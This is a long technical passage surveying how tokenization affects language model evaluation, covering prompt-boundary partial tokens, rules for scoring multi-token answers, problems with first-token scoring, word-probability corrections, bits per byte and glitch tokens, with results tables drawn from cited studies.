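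Exact methods begin with the probability that the user actually wants, which concerns text and not a particular token sequence:

P(completion | prompt) = P(text begins with prompt + completion) ÷ P(text begins with prompt)

In the toy example, one third of the strings begin with AB and two thirds begin with A, so the probability of B after A is ½, as it should be.

ByteSampler, the method of Hayase and colleagues, computes this for a real model. It first builds a tree of the canonical token sequences that cover the prompt, in which only the last token may extend past the prompt's end. For "Hello wor", these include "Hello" followed by " world" or by another token that begins with " wor". ByteSampler picks one sequence in proportion to the probability the model assigns it, and the model then continues normally. To predict a single byte, ByteSampler instead adds up the probabilities of all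 sequences that agree on that byte.

Listing every possible token sequence would be infeasible if noncanonical ones counted. For random 100-character passages, an earlier exact method would have required the model to process about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens on average. ByteSampler required 24.2, compared with 23.5 for ordinary tokenization. It needs so few because byte-pair encoding can determine each token by looking only a limited distance ahead. Most of the prompt therefore has only one possible split, and the tree of possible sequences branches only near the end.

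The method is exact except that it ignores the probability the model assigns to noncanonical sequences. For OLMo 2 1B, blocking tokens that would create such sequences changed the prediction loss by less than 0.03%, so the omission is unlikely to matter much in ordinary text.

The next table compares the two remedies. The copying results come from Xu and colleagues, and the others from Hayase and colleagues.

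| Test | No remedy (%) | Token healing (%) | ByteSampler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying Chinese, Qwen3 32B | 15.4 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Copying German, Qwen3 32B | 16.4 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Copying code, Qwen3 32B | 5.1 | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Next English character, OLMo 2 1B | 29.5 | 71.6 | 81.6 |
| Next Chinese character, Qwen3 1.7B | 32.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |

Token healing recovers most of the loss, but in German it still scored six points below the shorter prompts that ended at a token boundary. ByteSampler did better than those shorter prompts because it could also use the characters they left out. Its perfect scores come from a copying task, so they show that it repairs the boundary, not that it makes a model more capable.

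ByteSampler's correction barely affects generation speed. Llama 3.1 8B took 2.84 seconds to write 512 bytes with it and 2.85 seconds without it. Generating the whole text byte by byte took 13.7 seconds, but an evaluator who only wants to fix the end of the prompt does not need to do that.

A developer could also address the problem in training. While training DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek randomly split some tokens that combine punctuation marks so the model would also see the split versions. According to Xu and colleagues, DeepSeek did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping ordinary tokenization in training and fixing the boundary at inference, because random splits make the encoding less efficient and may spread a string's probability over many token sequences.

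### Code benchmarks

The clearest distortion of a benchmark score comes from HumanEval Random Span. HumanEval is a set of Python tasks graded by running the model's code against tests. In the Random Span version, the prompt includes part of the solution, cut off at a random point. Hayase and colleagues removed the code that normally follows the missing span and had a small Qwen3 model finish the program.

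The model passed 56.5% of the tasks with ordinary tokenization, 71.6% with token healing, 74.1% with the best backtracking method and 82.4% with ByteSampler. The model and the visible prompts were the same throughout, so the ordinary score understated the model's ability to finish these programs by about 26 points.

The original HumanEval is a less clear case. Its prompts contain the start of a function and a description of what it should do, and end in a line break. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) compares code models with different tokenizers on this benchmark. One tokenizer, Identity, allows a token to combine letters or digits with spaces and line breaks. Models with this tokenizer could not produce valid code from HumanEval's prompts without token healing, probably because the end of the prompt split a token they had learned. Token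 healing made very little difference for the Llama and GPT-4 tokenizers.

The line break can therefore ruin a HumanEval score, but the evidence for this comes from an unusually permissive tokenizer. Some evaluation code strips the final line break from the prompts and some keeps it, but neither choice is safe for every tokenizer. If a tokenizer joins the description's closing quotation marks to the line break, stripping the break creates a partial token. No one appears to have published a controlled test of the two variants, so their scores should not be compared with each other.

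### The space in the chess prompts

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight tested how well language models play chess by giving them a list of moves to continue. *Practical consequences of tokenization details* (Cook, 2025) quotes Dynomight's observation that open models played "much, much worse" when the prompt ended in a space after the move number than when it ended in "2." and the model generated the space itself.

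The partial token problem is a likely explanation, since the space before each move in a normal list shares a token with the start of that move. But the quoted passage gives no scores to measure the effect, and the two prompts, as Cook reproduces them, also differ by a period after the first move number.

The space also does not explain why most of the models played badly. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarizes Dynomight's follow-up experiments, in which GPT-4o played nearly as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the only model that had played well at first. The two most effective changes were giving the model three examples of positions and valid moves, and having it repeat the whole game before choosing its next move. Dynomight's main explanation was that models play worse in a chat format than when they continue a plain list of moves.

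## How should answers and texts of several tokens be scored?

An evaluator must combine the probabilities of several tokens into one score, even when the prompt ends at a token boundary. Averaging the log-probabilities over tokens makes the score depend on the tokenizer. Summing them, or dividing the sum by the number of bytes, avoids this. Scoring only the first token is riskier. For one chat model, the answer this method picked differed from the answer the model wrote on half of the questions. Ignoring noncanonical tokenizations rarely matters.

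### Four scoring rules

An answer's log-probability adds up one term per token, and no term is above zero, so longer answers tend to have lower totals. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that choosing the highest total may often mean choosing the shortest answer, and describes three alternatives to the plain sum. For a question x and an answer a, the four rules are:

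- Sum: log P(a | x)
- Mean per token: log P(a | x) ÷ number of tokens in a
- Mean per byte: log P(a | x) ÷ number of bytes in a
- Correction for unconditional probability: log P(a | x) − log P(a | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt can be an empty string, a start-of-text token or a placeholder such as "Answer:". Subtracting the second term shows how much the question raises the answer's probability, so a phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common. This requires an extra run of the model for each answer.

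Suppose answer X has a total log-probability of −2.3 (a probability of about 0.10) and answer Y has −2.7 (about 0.07). X is 10 bytes long and Y is 15, and after a neutral prompt their log-probabilities are −8.0 and −6.0. The tokenizer encodes Y as three tokens. The table compares the results when it encodes X as one token and as four.

| Rule | X as one token | X as four tokens | Y | Selected answer |
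|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −2.30 | −2.30 | −2.70 | X in both cases |
| Mean per token | −2.30 | −0.58 | −0.90 | Y if X is one token, X if it is four |
| Mean per byte | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.18 | Y in both cases |
| Unconditional correction | 5.70 | 5.70 | 3.30 | X in both cases |

In this example, only the per-token mean changes with the split. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) likewise points out that two models can assign the same probability to every string and still get different per-token scores. The other three rules give different answers, so an evaluator still needs a reason to choose one rule over the others.

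Dividing an answer's log-probability by its length can also bias the score. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for language model evaluations, compares the scoring rules on each dataset using 15 models. It specifies division by characters for five datasets, including HellaSwag and MMLU, when the model scores the text of the answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, this rule gives some models slightly higher accuracy only because "yes" has one more character than "no". For example, if "yes" has a log-probability of −1.0 and "no" has −0.9, the sum selects "no", but dividing by characters gives −0.33 and −0.45, which selects "yes".

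EleutherAI's harness reports the plain sum as "acc" and the byte-normalized sum as "acc_norm", according to *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian. The two give the same result when the answers are single letters, because all have the same length. For English text, dividing by bytes is almost the same as dividing by characters.

Some evaluations score different models by different methods. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scores open-weight models by length-normalized log-probabilities but uses written answers for closed models, whose probabilities are not available. A gap between an open and a closed model on this benchmark may therefore come partly from the scoring method.

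Results depend on the text being scored as well as the scoring rule. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, turned the options of 88,910 multiple-choice questions into complete statements and, for each question, selected the statement with the highest mean log-probability per token. Across 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, accuracy rose only slowly with size under this method, but rose sharply when the models were asked to choose from a list.

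In a check on 51 models, the researchers kept the question and the list in the prompt and compared the probabilities of the options. These results scaled like the written answers, so the flat trend comes mainly from removing the question and the list, not from using probabilities. Dividing by the number of tokens may have affected individual models but is unlikely to explain a trend across so many.

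### Why the first token is not enough

Some evaluators avoid the length problem by scoring only the first token of each answer. This works only if the answers begin with different tokens and the model is about to write one of them.

Names often break the first condition. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) gives the example of Adam Smith and Adam Lambert, whose names share the token "Adam". Even two tokens may not be enough, since "George Washington" also begins the name of the scientist George Washington Carver. Interpretability researchers often take the same shortcut when they measure how strongly a model predicts a name.

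A shared token is harder to notice when it is a space. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined G-Eval, in which a model rates a text with a number. The prompt ends in "Coherence:", and for Qwen3 4B the five ratings had a combined next-token probability of only 0.0000126. Adding a space to the start of each rating raised this to 0.994, but all five ratings then began with the same space token, so their first-token scores were identical. The same thing happened with all seven models tested.

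The second condition fails when a chat model begins its reply with "Sure" or refuses to answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that ranking the options by probability suited older base models, which followed instructions poorly and wrote text that was hard to interpret. Chat models can state an answer, which may differ from the option whose first token is most probable.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They gave six chat models the MMLU questions, told them to reply with a single letter, and used a trained classifier to identify the option in each written reply.

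| Model | Questions where the methods disagree (%) | Accuracy, written answer (%) | Accuracy, first token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

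Methods with similar accuracy can still disagree on many questions. The two methods differ in accuracy by less than a point for Mistral 7B v0.1, but they select different options on 15% of the questions. These disagreements matter most for surveys of a model's opinions, which have no correct answers and whose results depend entirely on which options the method selects. On OpinionQA, a set of public opinion questions, the disagreement for Llama 2 7B reached 66.2%.

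Refusals caused part of this. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but its first-token score there did not reflect the refusals. A sample answer in the prompt could also distort the result. When the prompt illustrated the format with "Answer: C", the first-token method selected C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

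These disagreements come from the evaluator's assumption that the next token is the answer. They are not strictly tokenization artifacts, because a model that wrote whole words could also begin with "Sure".

One remedy is to write the start of the reply for the model. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) found that an option letter was Llama 3.1 8B's most probable first token on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. When they began the reply with a phrase ending in "my answer is:", the share rose to 99.3%. Accuracy computed from the option letters' probabilities alone rose much less, from 63.1% to 68.4%, so those probabilities had been informative even when another token was more probable.

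Gemma 2 9B gained more, rising from 33.9% to 72.1%. Instructing the model to answer only with one of the options raised its score almost as much, to 70.2%. But the added phrase does not work reliably for every model. Phi-4's first token was an option letter on only 41.2% of MMLU questions even with the phrase, and Gemma 7B's accuracy on a test of moral decisions fell from 77.5% to 64.3%.

Guo and colleagues found a case in which the first-token score was almost unrelated to the model's reply. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Qwen3 4B's most probable next token was an answer letter on 98% of the items, because the model answered the quoted question first. The median combined probability of the five numbers was about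 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The scoring method rescaled these tiny probabilities to add up to one, which produced an ordinary-looking forecast. For three Qwen3 models, the forecasts were on average no better than chance at ranking which questions a reader would get right, with a mean area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.493, where 0.5 is chance. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the mean AUC to 0.615, but the forecasts still had a slightly larger squared error than a constant forecast of 50%.

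Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the options' first tokens before rescaling them. If the total is below one half, the model is more likely to begin with something else. A low total is a warning, but the score may still be useful. In lm-polygraph, a library that estimates how confident a model is in an answer, the tokens "True" and "False" had almost no probability on a trivia test, but their relative probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUC of 0.860.

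Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents face the same choice of method. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on ten open-weight models, using 32 million simulated answers and data from real respondents. Agreement between the simulated and real data was measured with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here gives every option equal weight. Forcing the model to write one complete option scored 0.15 higher than using first-token probabilities on a US election survey and 0.22 to 0.24 higher on two German ones. On a US survey of social attitudes, the difference was not significant.

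Part of the gap arose because first-token methods produced more invalid answers, which counted as wrong, but these methods were also less stable. When the researchers reversed the options or replaced their text with letters, the largest models' agreement with their own answers across versions was 0.27 with first-token scoring and 0.74 with forced choice, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

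First-token scoring is still used. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) estimates model values from the 20 most probable first tokens, the most that many commercial interfaces return. If an option is missing from the 20, it receives an equal share of the leftover probability, capped at the probability of the least likely option that did appear. If no usable option appears, all options receive the same probability. These equal probabilities look like indecision, although the model may have been about to refuse.

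### Probability assigned to the wrong word

Scoring every token of an answer doesn't account for where the answer ends. The probability of the tokens in "George Washington" includes the probability of "George Washington Carver". The same problem affects single words, because the space after a word belongs to the next token.

Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, compare "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "matron" as " mat" followed by "ron". Multiplying the two token probabilities can never give "matron" a higher probability than "mat", although "matron" makes far more sense here. If the model were certain of " mat" and then certain of "ron", both words would get a probability of one, and the probabilities of all possible words would add up to more than one.

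The missing factor is the probability that the word is finished. Oh and Schuler and, independently, Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derived this correction:

P(word | context) = P(word's tokens | context) × P(new word next | context + word) ÷ P(new word next | context)

"New word next" means the next token begins a new word. Pimentel and Meister also count the end of the text, and punctuation if the researcher treats it as a separate word. The model already computes the probability of each of these, so the correction doesn't require running it again.

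Suppose that after "I was a", the token " mat" has a probability of 0.02, and that it is followed by "ron" with a probability of 0.9 and by a new word with a probability of 0.1. The usual method gives "mat" 0.020 and "matron" 0.018. If a new word is certain to follow both "a" and "matron", the correction lowers "mat" to 0.002 and leaves "matron" at 0.018, which makes "matron" nine times as probable as "mat". The usual method instead includes the 0.1 probability that the word ends at "mat" in the score of the next word, "in", because "in" and "ron" are alternatives for the same token position.

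The factors for neighboring words cancel over a whole sentence, so the total probability hardly changes. The error therefore has little effect on the score of a long text, but it can affect research on individual words, such as psychologists' use of a word's surprisal (its negative log-probability) to predict how long people take to read it.

One example is "After the guests left the room turned cold". Readers first take "the room" as what the guests left, and have to reinterpret it at "turned". GPT-2 models assign a high probability to a comma after "room", so the space there is improbable. The usual method counts that improbability toward "turned", and the correction counts it toward "room". With the correction, Oh and Schuler's estimates of the slowdown on the two words after "turned" fell, significantly in all but one comparison. Earlier research had found that estimates from language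 models were too low for how much such sentences slow people down, and the correction makes the underestimate larger.

For ordinary texts, the effect is small and its direction is unsettled. Oh and Schuler found that corrected surprisal predicted reading times less well on two collections of texts, especially for models early in training. Using fully trained models, Pimentel and Meister found slight improvements on four collections, including the same two. Oh and Schuler suspect that differences in the regression models explain the conflict. Even with the correction, both studies confirmed the earlier finding that larger models predict reading times less well than smaller ones.

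The formula assumes that no token spans two words, so it does not apply directly to tokenizers such as SuperBPE. The first word of a text needs a slightly different formula because it usually has no leading space.

### How much splitting a word lowers its probability

The example of X and Y assumed that splitting X into more tokens leaves its total log-probability unchanged. In a trained model, the split can change the total too. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much probability a string gains when the tokenizer has a single token for it. Other researchers use "tokenization bias" for a different effect, the partial token problem.

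Tokenizers give tokens to the most frequent strings, so simply comparing strings that have their own token with strings that don't would be misleading. Researchers also cannot compare two splits of the same word in one model, because the model was trained on only one of them. Lesci and colleagues solved this with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below an arbitrary cutoff.

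Byte-pair encoding stops at a chosen vocabulary size, so the researchers ran it past that point to see which tokens it would have added next. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the last tokens added are very similar to the first ones excluded, except that the model reads the excluded strings as two tokens. They took a window of 5,000 tokens around the cutoff and measured the average log-probability of each string across the contexts where it occurred. They then fitted a line with a jump at the cutoff. The size of the jump is the estimated effect of a string being one token instead of two.

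In a model with 57 million parameters, not counting its token vectors, strings just inside the vocabulary had a log-probability of −7.72, and those just outside had −10.60. The difference of 2.88 nats (natural-log units) means having its own token made a string 17 to 18 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7.

A perfect model would show no effect, because it would give the string its true probability under any split. An untrained model shows a very large effect, because it multiplies in the probability of a random guess twice instead of once. The effect dropped sharply early in training. After that, it grew slowly in the small model and did not shrink even in the largest ones. It was similar for vocabularies of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and smaller for one of 8,000. The estimates were unstable with windows of fewer than 500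 tokens but stable with at least 1,000 on each side.

In the earlier example, if splitting X into two tokens carried a penalty of 1 nat, its log-probability would fall from −2.3 to −3.3, below Y's −2.7, and even the plain sum would select a different answer. Dividing by bytes would not remove the penalty. Correcting for unconditional probability might cancel part of it, since both terms use the same tokens, but Lesci and colleagues did not test this.

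The size of the effect on real benchmarks is uncertain. The models were small and trained mostly on English, and the estimate applies to strings near the cutoff, averaged over all kinds of contexts. The split may matter much less when a question strongly implies one answer. Still, although the plain sum doesn't favor any way of splitting the text at test time, it can't undo what the model learned from the tokenizer's splits.

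### Counting only the canonical tokenization

All of these scores count only the probability of each string's canonical tokenization and leave out its other tokenizations. Vieira and colleagues point out that the scores for all possible strings can therefore add up to less than one. One fix is to divide each score by the total probability of all canonical token sequences.

Scoring only one tokenization of a text usually misses little of its probability. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated the missing probability by sampling alternative tokenizations and weighting them. Including them changed the log-probability by at most 0.5% in most cases. For an answer with a log-probability of −2.3, a 0.5% change is about 0.01 nats, or 1% of its probability, which could change the selected answer only in a near tie.

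The gap was larger for texts with long, complex words, which fits the extreme case of "Hypnopaturist" described earlier, so evaluators who score rare names or technical terms have more reason to check for it. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) reports that much of the remaining probability belongs to sequences that differ only slightly from the canonical one. Adding up the probabilities of these sequences gives a fast estimate of how much the canonical score leaves out.

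### Perplexity and bits per byte

The traditional score for a whole text is perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss per token. A perplexity of 6 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among six equally likely tokens. Perplexity, like the loss per token, is not comparable across tokenizers.

*Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion to bits per byte:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (mean loss per token in nats ÷ ln 2)

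Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. The conversion can reverse a ranking, as in this example of two models tested on the same text:

| Model | Loss per token (nats) | Perplexity | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 0.61 |
| B | 1.7 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |

Model A predicts the text better, even though model B has the lower perplexity. On one million bytes of text, A's total loss is about 609,000 bits and B's is about 645,000.

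The number of bytes must match the text that the model scored. If a document is too long for the model's context window and the model scores only the first half, dividing by the length of the whole document gives half the correct result. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, therefore multiplies the document's original byte count by the share of the text that the model scored.

Even with this correction, two models may still score different passages, because a context limit set in tokens would cover more of a long document for model A than for model B. Cutting the documents to the same number of bytes before tokenizing them avoids this, if the shortened text fits both models' context limits.

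## What do glitch tokens do to test results?

Glitch tokens can make a model misread a name or fail to copy a word, but they rarely change a benchmark score. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on four benchmarks and found that repairing the glitch tokens changed only 7 of about 31,600 results. Estimates of how many glitch tokens a vocabulary contains range from 0.1% to almost 20%, mainly because researchers define them differently.

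### The discovery

Every token has an embedding, a list of numbers, learned in training, that represents it inside the model. In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins grouped the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with the same tokenizer, into clusters of related tokens. When they looked up the token nearest the center of each cluster, the same odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

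In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) asked OpenAI's models to repeat glitch tokens. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A GPT-3 model answered that it couldn't hear the user, replied with insults, or spelled out unrelated words.

They then tried all 50,257 tokens on GPT-3 and gave the suspicious ones to ChatGPT. This left 374 problem tokens, of which they classed 133 as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The second group was mostly word fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

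Some outputs also varied at a temperature of zero, where software always picks the most probable next token and the same prompt should give the same reply every time. When asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", the GPT-3 model replied "You are not a robot" about as often as "You are a banana". Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several next tokens were almost equally probable and that rounding errors determined which one was picked. An evaluator who runs each question once at temperature zero would record one of these replies as if it were the model's only answer.

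In the follow-up post *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) compared 85 of the glitch tokens with 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings. Each prompt gave three examples of copying before the test string.

| Model | Glitch tokens copied (%) | English words copied (%) | Nonsense strings copied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21 | 82 | 89 |
| GPT-2 XL | 51 | 98 | 94 |
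| GPT-J | 20 | 100 | 100 |

The nonsense strings are the important control because the models had probably never seen them either, but the tokenizer splits them into familiar pieces. The failures therefore come from the tokens rather than the strangeness of the text.

### How a vocabulary acquires untrained tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI built the vocabulary from web text that included shopping sites, Reddit threads and game logs, then trained the models on more carefully selected text. Several of the strings, including SolidGoldMagikarp, are the names of Reddit users who posted a huge number of comments in a forum for counting upward. A name that appears often in the text used to build the vocabulary gets its own token, even if the model is later trained on almost none of those comments.

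One repetitive file can be enough to add tokens to a model's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a code model, to a single document that repeated placeholder Latin to show how long a variable name can be in Java.

Byte-pair encoding also keeps the intermediate pieces of its merges in the vocabulary. The GPT-2 vocabulary contains both " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan". The tokenizer uses the longer token whenever the full name appears, so the shorter one rarely appears in the tokenized training data.

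A model learns a token's input embedding from text that contains the token. If the token never occurs in the training data, its embedding stays near its random starting values or shrinks toward zero under weight decay, a training setting that gradually shrinks a model's weights. The model therefore receives a vector with no useful information about the string. Training also keeps lowering the token's output probability, because it is never the correct next token. As a result, the model may be unable to read or write the token.

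### Finding glitch tokens automatically

Land and Bartolo's method has three steps:

1. Set aside tokens that ordinary text cannot produce, using the decode-and-encode check described earlier, and tokens that contain only part of a character.
2. Rank the remaining tokens by how untrained their embeddings look. Many models have separate tables for input and output embeddings. For these, the method uses the length of the input embedding, and the shortest are the most suspicious. If a model uses one table for both, the method compares each embedding with the average embedding of tokens known to be unused.
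3. Test the most suspicious 2% with three prompts that strongly encourage the model to write the token. One describes a device that repeats its input and shows the token about 20 times. If the token's probability never reaches 1% in the first three positions of any reply, the method confirms it as under-trained.

The comparison in the second step uses cosine distance. For a token's embedding e and the average unused embedding u, it is:

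distance = 1 − (e · u) ÷ (‖e‖ × ‖u‖)

A distance of zero means that the two vectors point in the same direction, so the token resembles one that the model never saw.

The researchers checked the method on OLMo v1.7 7B, whose training data is public. The embedding measures closely tracked how often each token appeared in training, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. Of all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed the prompt test. Testing only the 993 most suspicious tokens, about 2% of the total, found 175 of those failures (92%).

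The results also support the explanation that mismatched data causes glitch tokens. GPT-NeoX 20B and its tokenizer were trained on the same dataset, and the method confirmed only 10 tokens. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but different training data, and had 175. Likewise, GPT-2 XL had 67 confirmed tokens, while GPT-J, which borrowed GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200. These models differ in other ways too, but both comparisons fit the explanation.

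### Why the counts differ so much

Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary as glitch tokens. Llama 3 8B had 556, about 0.4%. Their method tests only the 2% of tokens it ranks as most suspect, which limits the count for a few models. In Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates turned out to be glitch tokens, so there are probably more outside that 2%. Researchers still use the test, for example to compare tokenizers for code in *From Where Words Come* (2026).

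*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition, under which a token is a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or state its length in characters. Tang and colleagues applied these three tasks to every token in ten models. Llama 3.1 8B failed at least one task on 17.17% of its vocabulary and Qwen 3.8 27B on 11.86%. For the other models, the rate ranged from 12.4% to 19.5%.

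The next table divides the failures for five of the models, using the paper's counts under stricter and looser definitions.

| Model | Fails repetition | Passes repetition, fails spelling | Fails only length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 | 4,846 | 5,447 | 22,026 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10,049 | 3,439 | 2,390 | 15,878 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 23,464 | 11,688 | 13,135 | 48,287 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21,740 | 7,820 | 6,485 | 36,045 |
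| Qwen 3.8 27B | 16,884 | 6,822 | 5,745 | 29,451 |

The wider definition seems to mix under-training with weak knowledge of spelling. The two Llama models share a tokenizer, but the larger one has 56% fewer length-only failures and only 14% fewer repetition failures. The larger Gemma model has 51% fewer length-only failures and 7% fewer repetition failures than the smaller one. A token missing from the training data should be about as hard for a larger model to repeat as for a smaller one, whereas letter counting improves with model size.

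Tang and colleagues point out that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the length task, so failures depend on the token and not only on a general inability to count. The tokens that fail could still be longer or less common words whose letters the model has not learned. Tang and colleagues also show that their ranking of repair methods stays the same if they drop the length task.

The repetition task alone flags 21 times as many tokens in Llama 3.1 8B as Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B. In that task, the model gets one prompt and must copy the token exactly, while Land and Bartolo show the token many times and require only that the model give it a 1% probability. A model that turns "bsite" into "website" fails the first test but could easily pass the second.

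Li and colleagues' examples show how much the wider definition can include. Llama 2 13B repeated the common German word "wurden" as "werden", and GPT-4 declined to repeat an offensive word. Llama 2's 7B and 13B chat models use the same tokenizer, but their lists of glitch tokens overlapped by only 34%. On average, the listed tokens made up more than 2% of the text in three chat datasets. Tokens that common are unlikely to be missing from a model's training data.

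### Harm to ordinary tasks

Failing to repeat an isolated string matters little by itself, so Tang and colleagues also tested tasks closer to ordinary use. For each of five models, they randomly drew 2,000 tokens from that model's list of glitch tokens and put them into questions about named entities, sentences to copy word for word, and code that used the token as a variable or function name. The table gives the average accuracy before and after they repaired the tokens.

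| Task | Original (%) | Repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a named entity | 43.7 | 69.3 |
| Copying a sentence | 39.5 | 65.7 |
| Completing code | 52.6 | 68.3 |
| Average | 45.2 | 67.8 |

The original models failed at least one of the three tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. The repair changes only how the text is split into tokens, so the gain of 22.6 points comes from tokenization. The cause of the remaining errors is less clear, because the test has no matching set of ordinary words and a question about an obscure name can be hard however the name is split.

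A glitch token also makes the text after it harder to predict. In passages of about 200 tokens that contained one sampled glitch token, the repair lowered the loss per byte by 8.4% on average, and the loss on the 32 tokens after the glitch token by 3.8%. One unusual string can therefore noticeably worsen a model's bits per byte on a short text.

### Repairing the split

In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a model asked about "fortawesome" describes a game about building forts. When the name is written with a space, as "fort awesome", the model correctly describes a library of icons. The repair is meant to produce the correct answer without changing the text.

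The simplest way to deal with a glitch token is to delete the merge rule that creates it. In Llama 3.1 8B, this fixed 37% of the glitch tokens but caused failures on 10% of the tokens that had worked, so the total number of failures rose. Working tokens can fail because longer tokens depend on the same merges. In Qwen 3.8, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also prevents the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure".

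GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer unchanged and prepares a replacement for each glitch token in advance. It searches for sequences of normal tokens that spell the same bytes, tests up to eight candidates with a range of prompts, and confirms the best one with four more prompts. When a glitch token appears in a user's text, GlitchPatch swaps in the replacement before the model receives the text.

Across the ten models, GlitchPatch repaired 85.1% of glitch tokens, compared with 70.7% for the best of three earlier methods, all of which change the model or intervene in it. The average share of the vocabulary that failed at least one task dropped from 14.9% to 2.3%. Normal tokens tested alone are unaffected, because GlitchPatch never replaces them.

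These results don't show that all the repaired tokens were under-trained. Splitting a token into smaller pieces also reveals more of its spelling, which would help a model that uses the word correctly but hasn't learned which letters it contains.

### GPT-5 and later models

OpenAI does not publish GPT-5's weights, but in 2025 it released gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models with the same vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. Researchers can therefore use the gpt-oss embeddings to find tokens worth testing in GPT-5. When asked to repeat one of these tokens, the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 wrote a Malayalam word instead.

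Many of the other suspicious tokens were Chinese phrases from advertisements for lotteries, gambling and adult websites. In one test, GPT-5 tried four times to translate each of 49 such tokens and name its language. It was right every time for 18 tokens and wrong every time for 19. Claude 4 answered correctly throughout, so the phrases were not too difficult.

These tokens had unusually long embeddings, although Land and Bartolo's method is designed to find short ones. Similarly, Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens close to the center of all the embeddings in GPT-2 small and GPT-J, but far from it in GPT-2 XL. An unusual embedding is therefore only a reason to test a token, and what it indicates varies by model.

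Tang and colleagues also list GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models with glitch tokens, but the evidence they cite is weak. For GPT-6, they cite a bug report about endless repetition, which can have other causes. For Opus 5, they cite a forum post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, which reports that when prompted with "see the below" followed by a dash, the model sometimes wrote what looked like the rest of a user's message.

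Readers of the post had mixed success reproducing this. One saw it in about 70% of attempts, while another failed more than 30 times on Anthropic's website but succeeded through the API. The prompt contains only common words and a dash, and variants such as "see the math proof below" also worked. The post does not identify an under-trained token, and the behavior looks more like confusion about whose turn it is to speak, as one reader suggested.

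### Effects on benchmarks

A glitch token can enter a test set in any rare string, such as a username, product code, variable name or phrase from a spam website. One in a question can keep the model from identifying a name, and one in an answer option can make that option very improbable, regardless of what the model learned in training. One in a worked example placed before every question could affect the whole test. Only models with the token in their vocabulary have this problem, so its effect could be mistaken for a difference in ability between models.

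Experiments on random token sequences, which some interpretability researchers use, are especially likely to include glitch tokens. Llama 3 8B has 556 confirmed glitch tokens, so a sequence of 100 tokens drawn uniformly at random from its vocabulary has about a 35% chance of containing at least one.

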